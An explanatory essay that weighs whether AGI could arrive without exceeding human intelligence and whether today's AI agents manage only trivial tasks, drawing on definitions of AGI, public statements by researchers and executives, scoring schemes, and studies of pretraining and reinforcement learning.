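# Whether AGI could arrive without AI surpassing human intelligence, and whether today's AI agents handle only trivial tasks

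## What do the two claims say, and what do their terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that could handle most or all of the mental tasks people handle, rather than a single kind such as chess or translation. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 in a discussion of automated military production, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel brought it into wider use around 2002. Several companies now say they intend to build AGI. AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains is usually called superintelligence, and it might follow AGI. The same companies already sell AI agents, which are systems that carry out a piece of work rather than only answering questions about it, as a chatbot would.

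People often make two claims about AI together, perhaps because both express doubt about it. The first is a forecast that AGI will arrive while AI stays no smarter than people. The second is a judgement that today's agents can do only trivial tasks. Each claim is loose enough that two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree on whether the claim is true, largely because they mean different things by "AGI", "agent" or "trivial".

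### AGI and superintelligence

The least demanding common definition of AGI is a system that does most cognitive tasks about as well as the median person. Below, "AGI" has this meaning unless another definition is given.

OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a different bar, describing AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is harder to meet than it may look, because the median person would be a poor accountant or nurse. A system could match the median person at nearly everything and still do each job worse than the people who do it for a living. The charter also requires autonomy, which the median-person test does not.

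A third definition of AGI concerns learning. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles (a family of abstract reasoning tests), argued in 2019 that skill at any given task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. He judges intelligence by how efficiently a system turns limited experience into new skills, and AGI would be a system that does this about as well as people do. A model that could pass every professional exam would still not meet this definition if it needed a million examples to learn what a student learns from ten.

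The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some authors also require the system to outperform large groups of experts, such as a whole research field, and not just the best individual. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind put AGI and superintelligence on one scale. Their "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and their "superhuman" AGI outperforms all of them. Those two levels are far apart, and a system between them would be smarter than most people without being a superintelligence.

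### How a language model becomes an agent

Today's agents are built around a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Developers train it in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they run it on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. At each point in the text, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the actual next word. Over trillions of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because these help it predict what comes next in a textbook or a proof. The pretrained model continues a text roughly as a person might have, which is one source of the intuition that AI will stop at the human level.

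The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Sometimes the score reflects human ratings. In other cases a computer can work it out alone, by running a program against its tests or comparing an answer with the known solution. With this second kind of score, the model has no human example to copy, and an attempt scores well if it works, whether or not a person would have done it that way.

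A model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers surround it with software, called a scaffold, that turns some of that text into actions. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, gave an example in February 2026. He asked an agent, in plain English, to build a dashboard that would analyse the video from his home cameras. According to NewsX's *Who is Andrej Karpathy?* (2026), the agent logged into a server, set up keys for secure access, downloaded and benchmarked an AI model, built a web page and wrote a report. When it ran into errors, it searched for solutions and fixed them. The job took about 30 minutes, and Karpathy did not intervene.

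A run like this repeats a short cycle. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools, such as a command line and a web search. The model outputs a command, such as one that downloads the video model, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text so far. If the download fails because a software library is missing, the result is an error message. The model then receives the request, its earlier command and the error together, and outputs a command that installs the library. The scaffold runs that command, the download now succeeds, and the cycle continues until the model outputs a closing message instead of a command.

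This design has two weaknesses. A wrong assumption in an early step stays in the text, and later steps build on it. The model's numbers also do not usually change during the work, so information from the job about Karpathy's cameras is lost by the next one unless the scaffold saved a note.

### Strong and weak forms

In its strong form, the first claim is that AI will reach AGI but never exceed people. No observation could confirm a "never", so anyone who holds this view needs an argument that AI's abilities have a ceiling. A single system that clearly surpassed people across the board would refute it. The weak form is that years will pass between AGI and superintelligence. The length of that interval depends on how both terms are defined. For the same history, it is much longer if AGI means matching the median person than if it means matching the greatest scientists.

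The strong form of the second claim is that agents can do only trivial tasks. One well-documented counterexample is enough to refute it. The weak form is that people can trust agents to work unsupervised only on trivial tasks. This is far harder to refute, because even many successes don't disprove it if somebody was checking each one. Testing it requires knowing how often agents fail when nobody checks their work, and how much harm those failures do.

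"Trivial" could mean that a task is quick, that it needs no special knowledge, or that little is lost if it goes wrong. A quick task can still have serious consequences, such as cancelling the wrong flight. Researchers mostly use the first sense and measure a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. By that measure the camera dashboard was not trivial. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026) reports Karpathy's estimate that it would have taken him a whole weekend three months earlier. Judged by its stakes, it was close to trivial, since the cameras were his own and he could see at once whether the page worked. His account is one man's anecdote about a hobby project, but if it is accurate, it counts against the strong form and barely affects the weak form.

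### What Karpathy, Acemoglu and Zuckerberg have said about agents

Karpathy is also the best-known source for the second claim. Coacci (2025), in *As workers fear for AI job cuts, Open AI co-founder says AI*, reported his remarks on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He said of agents, "They just don't work", and expected that fixing them would take about a decade. He complained that they could not use a computer properly and lacked continual learning: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it."

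Karpathy had a demanding idea of an agent, though, and said one should think of it almost as an employee or an intern. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" the day before, and in Willison (2025), *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he attributed the apparent conflict to different definitions. A model that uses tools in a loop can work perfectly well and still be unable to do an intern's job.

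Karpathy later changed his verdict. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from 80 per cent manual coding in November to 80 per cent agent coding in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English" just* (2026). He still complained that the models made wrong assumptions and ran with them, did not ask when confused, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised anyone with code that mattered to "watch them like a hawk". In February he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", but that they still needed human direction, judgement and oversight. So he had dropped the strong form of the second claim, at least for programming, and kept something near the weak one. Wiblin, a podcast host who reviewed this and other signs of acceleration in 2026, found them less decisive than they first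 look and noted that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks.

By October 2026 Karpathy was describing agents that do in weeks what would have taken very experienced professionals years. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years* reports his estimates of how many people use each level of AI. About 6 billion people have barely used a language model, one to two billion use free tools, and around 20 million use frontier-grade models professionally in fields such as programming and mathematics. Only about 5,000 have the most powerful agents. He added that most professionals still see "only a modest uplift". Outsiders cannot check claims about systems they have no access to, but if he is roughly right, some of the disagreement over agents arises because people have used different systems.

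Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, forecast in 2024 that AI would automate only 5 per cent of the work in the US economy within ten years. According to Inc. Russia, he estimates that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20 per cent of that work. Judging by the spread of electricity and computers, he expects firms to automate only a quarter of this within ten years. He calls the 5 per cent figure a guess and grants that models have since improved faster than he expected. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, appears to have written the statements that circulated under Acemoglu's name in October 2026. The Tribune's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade, says* (2026) shows that the text was Suleyman's post on X introducing the July issue of his company's magazine.

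This supports the second claim less than the headlines suggest. Most of the gap between 100 per cent and 5 per cent comes from a judgement about what AI can do, but the final drop, from 20 to 5, is about how slowly firms change. A fifth of all the work in the United States is also hard to call trivial. Business Today reports that he expects the rest to take longer to automate because many jobs require judgement, social skills and reasoning along several dimensions at once.

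Acemoglu's view of agents is closer to the weak form. In March 2026 he granted that they were advancing faster than expected, but said they lacked reliability, judgement and understanding of the real world, according to Bug's *Nobelovac upozorava*. Two months later he called the plan to replace workers with agents a losing proposition. In La Nación's *Más ruido que resultados*, he gave the example of an X-ray technician, who handles about 30 activities, from taking patient histories to organising mammogram files. An agent might help with several of these, but Acemoglu doubts that it could move between all 30 as a person does. Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026) quotes him as saying that a job is a chain of varied activities and rarely one isolated task.

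Acemoglu also cites his own experience with speech-recognition software, which he has used to dictate his writing since 1997, when he developed trouble with his hands. A recent version advertised 99 per cent accuracy, but he still has to reread every email because the remaining errors can change the meaning. At that rate, a 200-word message would contain about two wrong words, and he cannot know in advance which ones. Still, he does not dismiss AI as trivial. Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen* reports that he warned in an October interview with CBS that AI could triple unemployment within ten years if nobody acts.

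Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told employees on July 2, 2026 that agents had not progressed as quickly as he had expected. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Tells Meta Employees AI Agents Are Advancing Slower Than Expected* contrasted this remark with Meta's planned spending of up to $145 billion for the year. Zuckerberg also thought the benefits might show within three to six months, according to Free Press Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta's AI Plans Fell Short Of Expectations*. He was expressing disappointment with the speed of progress, which does not settle how hard a task agents can do.

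### Who expects AGI without anything smarter?

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and now chief scientist of its parent company Alphabet, made the most prominent recent forecast of AGI. In October 2026 he said it was two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he had said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May. It also reports that he admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. He regards present agents as a practice run for AGI. In April he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as the missing parts, and the first two were also on Karpathy's list.

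Hassabis sets a much higher standard for AGI than matching the median person. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, reproduces the definition Hassabis gave at Davos in January, which describes AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", up to those of Einstein, Picasso and Mozart, as well as physical skill. He has also proposed an Einstein test. In the version in Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), a system that knows only what physicists knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. In the version in Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), it would start from the knowledge of 1901 and have to arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905. A machine that passed either version and could also compose like Mozart would have a range no human has ever had, so Hassabis can hardly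 be predicting an AGI no smarter than people.

The strong form of the first claim seems to have no well-known defender. Someone who held it would have to be confident both that machines can reach the human level and that they can go no further, and none of the familiar positions in the debate combines these two beliefs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, shares Hassabis's definition and expects no AGI this decade. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that machines would reach the human level at all. Among the optimists, Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke in January 2025 of AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which is above the level of the median person.

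More people hold the weak form, some without meaning to. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested that the world has already "whooshed by" AGI and is on its way to superintelligence, a description Hassabis flatly rejects. Anyone who agrees with Altman but sees no superintelligence yet has accepted that there is an interval between the two. How many years it lasts is still an open question.

### Why neither claim implies the other

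The first claim is about where improvement stops, and the second is about what agents can do now, so a person can hold either one without the other. In October 2025, Karpathy's position was that agents did not work and that their faults would take a decade to fix, but this set no limit on what would come afterwards. Someone could also believe that agents already do expert work but will level off at the standard of the best human experts because they learned from human work.

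The two claims are even in some tension. A system at the level of the median person would, by definition, do most of what that person can do at a desk, and much of that is not trivial. So if AGI arrives as forecast, the strong form of the claim about agents will no longer be true. The remaining connection is that the speed at which agents move from small tasks to large ones is some evidence of the pace of AI progress in general, which matters to anyone who expects a gap of years between AGI and superintelligence.

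## Can a system be AGI and still be no smarter than people?

The answer sometimes follows directly from how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people, so a system that only equalled them would not qualify. Under the median-person definition, a system that performed at exactly the median on every cognitive task would count as AGI, even though half of all adults would do better at any given task.

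Real systems, however, are far better at some tasks than at others. To say whether one is smarter than people, somebody has to decide which people to compare it with and how to combine its results on many tasks into one verdict. Much of the disagreement over AGI comes from those two decisions.

### Which people to compare it with

In the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate a system by how well it performs and by whether it is narrow or general. Emerging AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Competent AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, Expert AGI at the 90th, and Exceptional AGI (originally called Virtuoso) at the 99th. The highest level is Superhuman AGI, which they equate with superintelligence. They consider Competent AGI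 the closest match for many older definitions of AGI and place the definition in OpenAI's charter near Exceptional.

The percentiles refer to skilled adults, so a test of English writing compares the system only with people who are fluent in English. This makes a large difference for specialist work. Suppose only 2 per cent of adults can prepare a company's accounts. A system better than 99 per cent of all adults would be at the 50th percentile of those with the skill, which makes it only Competent. A Competent AGI would likewise translate like a typical translator and write code like a typical programmer. No single person can do all of this, so the system would exceed any individual in breadth even if it were unremarkable at each job.

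Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use the median-person definition of AGI. They equate this with Competent AGI, although that level is defined by the median of skilled adults, which is higher than the median of everyone. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, because current models already surpass people in many respects and mainly lack generality. By the time the models' weak abilities reach the median, their strong ones should be well past it. This is a prediction about how AI will develop and does not follow from the definition, but it would fail only if developers lost the strong abilities while improving the weak ones.

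The same group would call a system superintelligent only if it could beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with 2010 technology. But Genewein and colleagues note that a system that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. So someone who expects AI to level off at the standard of the best experts in every field is predicting a system smarter than any human who has lived.

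Some authors avoid the confusion by using separate names for different levels of AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, calls a system "weak" AGI if it performs tasks at the average human level and sometimes exceeds it. "Full" AGI performs roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, and the essay gives "super-human" as a related term. Under these definitions, only weak AGI could be no smarter than people overall.

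### One uneven system, several verdicts

Suppose ten equally important tasks cover all of cognition, and a system scores at the 99th percentile of adults on six, the 60th on two and the 20th on two. Whether it is AGI, and whether it is smarter than people, depends on the rule for combining those scores.

| Rule | Result | AGI? | Smarter than people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of tasks | Above the median on 8 of 10, at the 99th percentile on 6 | Yes | Yes, than nearly all adults |
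| Average percentile | 75 | Yes | Yes, than the median adult |
| Weakest task | 20th percentile | No | No |
| OpenAI's charter, if each job needs five of the tasks | No weak task in 22 per cent of jobs | No | No |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Above nearly all adults on only 6 of 10 | Does not apply | No |

A majority rule ignores the two weak tasks, so the verdict would be the same if the system scored nothing on them. An average lets strong results make up for weak ones. An average percentile of 75 would also rank the system above the 75th percentile of people, because percentiles are ranks and few people do well at everything. If abilities at the ten tasks were unrelated, only about one adult in 500 would average that high. These abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger, but it is still less than one in four.

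Weak tasks matter most when work combines several abilities. If each job needs five of the ten tasks, and every combination is equally common, only 56 of the 252 possible jobs avoid both weak tasks. The system would therefore struggle with most jobs, even though it beats most adults at most tasks. If each job needed only one task, it would do well in 80 per cent of them.

Some definitions of "superhuman" require that a system not be weak at any task. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), which uses game theory, calls an AGI superhuman if it outperforms a person in at least one game and the person outperforms it in none. Experts must also not judge its play below average in any game. The example system fails this test, and would still fail even if its six strong abilities exceeded any human's.

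On the DeepMind scale, the same system could land on very different levels depending on what "most" tasks means. Assume, for simplicity, that its percentiles also hold among skilled adults. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Exceptional AGI, because it reaches the 99th percentile on six tasks. If "most" means nine in ten, it is an Emerging AGI, three levels lower, because the highest percentile it reaches on that many tasks is the 20th. Morris and colleagues do not set the percentage, though they expect it to be very high but below 100. They also write that people can show a system is not AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. They treat learning new skills as a prerequisite for generality, so it matters which two tasks the system is weak at.

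According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scale treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. This would describe the example system better, but it would leave open the minimum degree a system needs to count as AGI.

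### A score for AGI

The most detailed attempt to put a number on AGI uses an average. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results, and take ten broad abilities from it. Each is worth 10 points:

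- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

A system that scores 100 counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 points for reasoning, and none for storing memories, which might involve recalling the name of someone the system "met" the day before. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their project page, so the latest official score is for a model from the previous year.

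The method gives no ability more than 10 points. GPT-5 got 10 for mathematics, and a model that solved problems no mathematician could solve would also get 10. A system could therefore score 100 by only just matching an educated adult in every area, or by far surpassing people in nine of them. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, and they describe current systems as narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks.

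They also warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 with a zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the scores with rules that give more weight to weak areas. GPT-5 gets 58 per cent by the ordinary average in this version, 16 by the geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root), and 0 by the harmonic mean, which weak scores lower even more. The same three rules give 75, 65 and 52 for the earlier example with two weak tasks. Its score falls much less because neither weak score is zero.

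The figure of 16 depends on how Fourati handled the missing memory score. The calculation multiplies scores together, so a zero would have made the result zero, and Fourati replaced it with one millionth. Using one ten-thousandth instead would have given about 25 per cent for the same model. Fourati prefers a measure that averages over the whole range of rules for combining scores, which gives 24 per cent, and cites as support its closeness to GPT-5's 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. Agreement with one or two benchmarks is weak evidence that this is the right way to combine abilities.

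The calculation illustrates how abruptly an uneven system could approach AGI. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in memory storage, which rises from 0 to 30 per cent. The ordinary average rises by 3 points, but the geometric mean jumps from 16 to about 55. If a system falls short of AGI only because it lacks one or two abilities, a single advance could make it AGI, and it would keep every ability that already exceeded the human level.

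### If people are not general either

A different argument rules out, by definition, AGI that is no smarter than people. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. People fail this test because narrow AI programs can estimate what a person's face looks like from a recording of their voice, or predict whether someone smokes from an image of the retina, and unaided people apparently cannot learn to do either.

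Yampolskiy also borrows a thought experiment from Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If a surgeon permanently rearranged them at random in an infant, the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The fibres would still carry all the information, but the visual part of the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. Yampolskiy concludes that human intelligence is specialised, that human-level AI is at most a subset of AGI, and that AGI is the same as superintelligence.

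The argument shows that human abilities have gaps, but its conclusion about AGI depends on a definition that few other people use. LeCun starts from the same premise and concludes that there is no such thing as AGI and that we should speak of human-level AI instead. Yampolskiy himself accepts that an AGI limited to the domains and capacity of human expertise would just be human-level AI. Anyone who claims that AGI could arrive without surpassing human intelligence could therefore use that term without changing what they mean.

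His opening example makes the claim harder to defend. In it, a company announces a human-level AI, and a customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number. It fails at both, and the company explains that most people would fail too. Nobody would build such a product, since ordinary computers have done both things for decades. Developers would have to withhold these abilities to make a system that was no better than people at anything.

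### Has AI already reached the human level?

Some researchers think that AGI already exists and is not superhuman. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are already artificial systems with general intelligence. Johnson, who described the commentary for the University of California, reports that they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier consists of adequate conversation and basic literacy. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues think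 the best language models meet the first two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the third.

Even if they are right, their AGI would be smarter than most people in the ordinary sense. Hardly anyone wins an olympiad medal, and fewer still can solve doctoral-level problems in several subjects. A system that met the expert tier would be well above the median person on those tasks, and human-level only in the sense that some human can do each of them.

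Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* that AGI had not arrived, and they expanded their case in Marcus's *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition. They say that the term originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that high scores on known tests are poor evidence of it because developers train models on those tests or similar material. Chatbots have passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting the judges' gullibility.

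They also argue that different processes can produce similar outputs. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including ones they had never seen, but nobody took this as a sign of abstract reasoning. In a more recent experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

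Morris and colleagues would reject the pigeon argument, since they define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it. The news experiment is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because overconfidence when evidence is thin is something a system does, and it leads to measurable errors. The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. It includes Acemoglu's low productivity forecast, which partly reflects how slowly firms adopt new tools, and 2023 studies of what AI could do in ordinary occupations.

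The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how well models cope with unfamiliar situations, but they also combine abilities by different rules. Chen and colleagues count achievements, while their critics regard one serious weakness as disqualifying. Marcus also co-authored the score from Hendrycks and colleagues, under which GPT-5 fell well short. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses claims about AGI under several families of definition, reaches the same result for tests of that kind, because they require parity with a well-educated adult across the whole profile of abilities and the systems of 2025 lacked it.

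Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, used a much looser test. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he thought we had already achieved AGI. Fridman had asked when an AI could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang was willing to count a company that succeeded briefly and then failed. He gave agents no chance of building Nvidia. Very few people could pass even the brief version, but passing it would be weak evidence of generality, since a lucky app might be enough. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial definition, under which AGI is AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object to it on similar grounds, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

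### Does the arrival of AGI mark anything?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that uneven abilities make the idea of an "AGI moment" meaningless. If a system is beyond experts in one field and behind children in another, the date its last weak ability reaches the median is a poor guide to what it can do or how dangerous it is. The paper he co-wrote with Hendrycks and colleagues supports this view by listing AI that could engineer a pandemic and AI that could attack critical infrastructure as separate developments, either of which could come before AGI.

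Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion from economics. Their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. The first nuclear explosion was a milestone because anyone could see that it had happened and what it meant. A system that met some definition of AGI would still have to spread through firms that need time to reorganise around it, and people would keep arguing about whether the definition was right.

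Both objections make the weak form of the first claim harder to test. A forecast that superintelligence will come years after AGI needs a date for AGI's arrival. If a system is much better at some tasks than others, that date could shift by years depending on the rule for what counts as AGI. Researchers can still test the claim by fixing a rule in advance, such as median human performance on nine tasks in ten, and then measuring the time from that point to superintelligence.

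The first claim is coherent if AGI means matching the median person and "no smarter than people" describes the overall result, allowing for some superhuman abilities. It contradicts itself under Yampolskiy's definition and under Hassabis's, which requires every human ability up to Einstein's. It also contradicts itself under the charter's definition if "no smarter" rules out doing most jobs better than people. Computers already exceed people at arithmetic, so an AGI that exceeds them at nothing is imaginable but not a serious forecast. To be one, the claim has to be that AI will fill in its weak areas, reach AGI with many abilities already above the human level, and stop well short of superintelligence.

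## Does learning from human data hold AI at the human level?

The best technical reason to expect AI to stop near the human level is that pretraining teaches language models to predict text that people wrote, even where those people were wrong. If a model learns everything from human text, its abilities might level off around those of the people who wrote it.

### What pretraining optimises

At each point in the training text, the model's penalty, called the log-loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the author actually wrote. A model that gave that word 90 per cent has a penalty of 0.11, and one that gave it 1 per cent has a penalty of 4.6. The average penalty over everything people write after a given context c is

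L(q) = −Σ p(w | c) log q(w | c) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here p(w | c) is the share of authors who continue the context c with word w, and q(w | c) is the model's probability for that word. H(p) measures how much authors vary in the word they choose, which the model cannot change. D(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the authors' and is zero only when the two are identical. So the best possible model by this measure reproduces the human distribution exactly, including human mistakes.

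Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who write about a question give the right answer and 30 per cent give the same wrong one. A model that assigns the two answers probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99 per cent has an average penalty of 1.39, because it is penalised heavily for the text written by people who were wrong. Further training would push that probability back towards 70 per cent.

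*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a model that has unlimited data and minimises log-loss on several experts' answers to the same questions. The model's output is the average of the experts' distributions, so its expected score is the average of their scores. It therefore does worse than the best expert, unless the experts are all equally good, in which case it matches them.

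The proof assumes that every expert answers every question equally often. Real authors mostly write about what they know, so someone who writes about heart surgery usually knows far more about it than other authors do. Zhang and colleagues note that without this assumption, a model might outperform every individual. The proof also assumes that the model picks answers in exact proportion to the probabilities it learned, but developers can have it pick them differently.

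### Predicting many authors and pooling their answers

Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2023 that the internet probably contains lists that give the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote such a list only had to multiply. To predict the primes, a model would have to factor the product, which nobody knows how to do quickly for large numbers. Similarly, a scientist writing a results section copies a measurement from an instrument, while a model predicting that section has to work out what the instrument would have shown.

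Improving well past the level of any author would still lower a model's log-loss. This removes one reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't show that training will produce abilities beyond the human level. Yudkowsky did not expect a model to factor large numbers. A model could also predict a great deal and still write like an ordinary person, since the text it continues usually reads that way.

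Combining many people's answers is a more dependable way to do better than an individual. If five judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837). But if they all learned from the same faulty textbook and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time.

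A language model can take something like this vote through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, it chooses words in proportion to its probabilities, as in the proof. Near 0, it almost always chooses the most likely word. Such a model would always correctly answer the question that 70 per cent of authors got right, but would always be wrong on a question that 70 per cent got wrong.

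Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. From about a billion games on the website Lichess, they trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data contained only the written moves and the results, with no board, rules or player ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

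At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, well above any player in their training data. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average but by more than 5 in some positions, as one would expect if it mainly removed blunders.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes alone don't explain the gap between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. A vote also cancels few mistakes when they vary too little, and players in the higher-rated sets varied less in their choice of moves, although the researchers could measure this only in common positions, such as openings.

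They warn that none of this is evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. Their theory does allow a model to combine experts with different strengths and so outperform each of them overall. Pooling expertise can therefore produce a system with broader abilities and fewer mistakes than any person, but it doesn't give the system a way to reach ideas that none of those experts has had.

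### Rewards that need no human example

A system that learns from results rather than from people has no such limit. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess, shogi and Go, but no human games. It began by playing random moves against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used both to look ahead. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the games' results, so the next search started from better suggestions. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours and defeated a champion program in each.

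AlphaZero also used far more computing power than the chess models in *Transcendence*, so the comparison is imperfect. But AlphaZero could improve by playing itself because the rules of chess determine who won, without human judgment.

Language models can learn in a similar way from checkable rewards, which are scores that a computer works out on its own. Developers had earlier relied on human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the language model learned to produce answers that the second model scored highly. Checkable rewards make the human comparisons unnecessary. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

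In a common version, the model attempts a problem perhaps 16 times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 16. The method therefore depends heavily on what the pretrained model can already do occasionally, and researchers disagree about how far training can take the model beyond that.

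Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), argued that reinforcement learning does not extend reasoning beyond what the model could already do. They compared models before and after this training using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. They found that the trained models' lines of reasoning were already present before this training, and that the training had made some correct solutions disappear.

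Suppose a model solves one problem in 5 per cent of attempts and another in 1 per cent, and training changes these rates to 60 and 0 per cent. The trained model is much better on a single attempt. Over 256 attempts, though, both models will almost certainly solve the first problem, but only the original can solve the second, with a 92 per cent chance of doing so. One weakness of this measure is that many attempts allow lucky guesses, since a final answer can be right when the reasoning is wrong.

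*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) disagrees, arguing that training perfects small skills the model already has, which lets it carry out long chains of reasoning that it couldn't before. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 95 per cent, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time. Whether to call this a new ability or a sharper old one is partly a question of wording, but only the trained model is useful for solving the problem.

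The dispute was still open in October 2026. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews evidence that pretrained models can already backtrack and check their work, and that reinforcement learning mostly teaches them when to do so. In one experiment it cites, starting the model's answer with a word such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. According to the paper's subtitle, the training adds "a few decisions the base model would not make".

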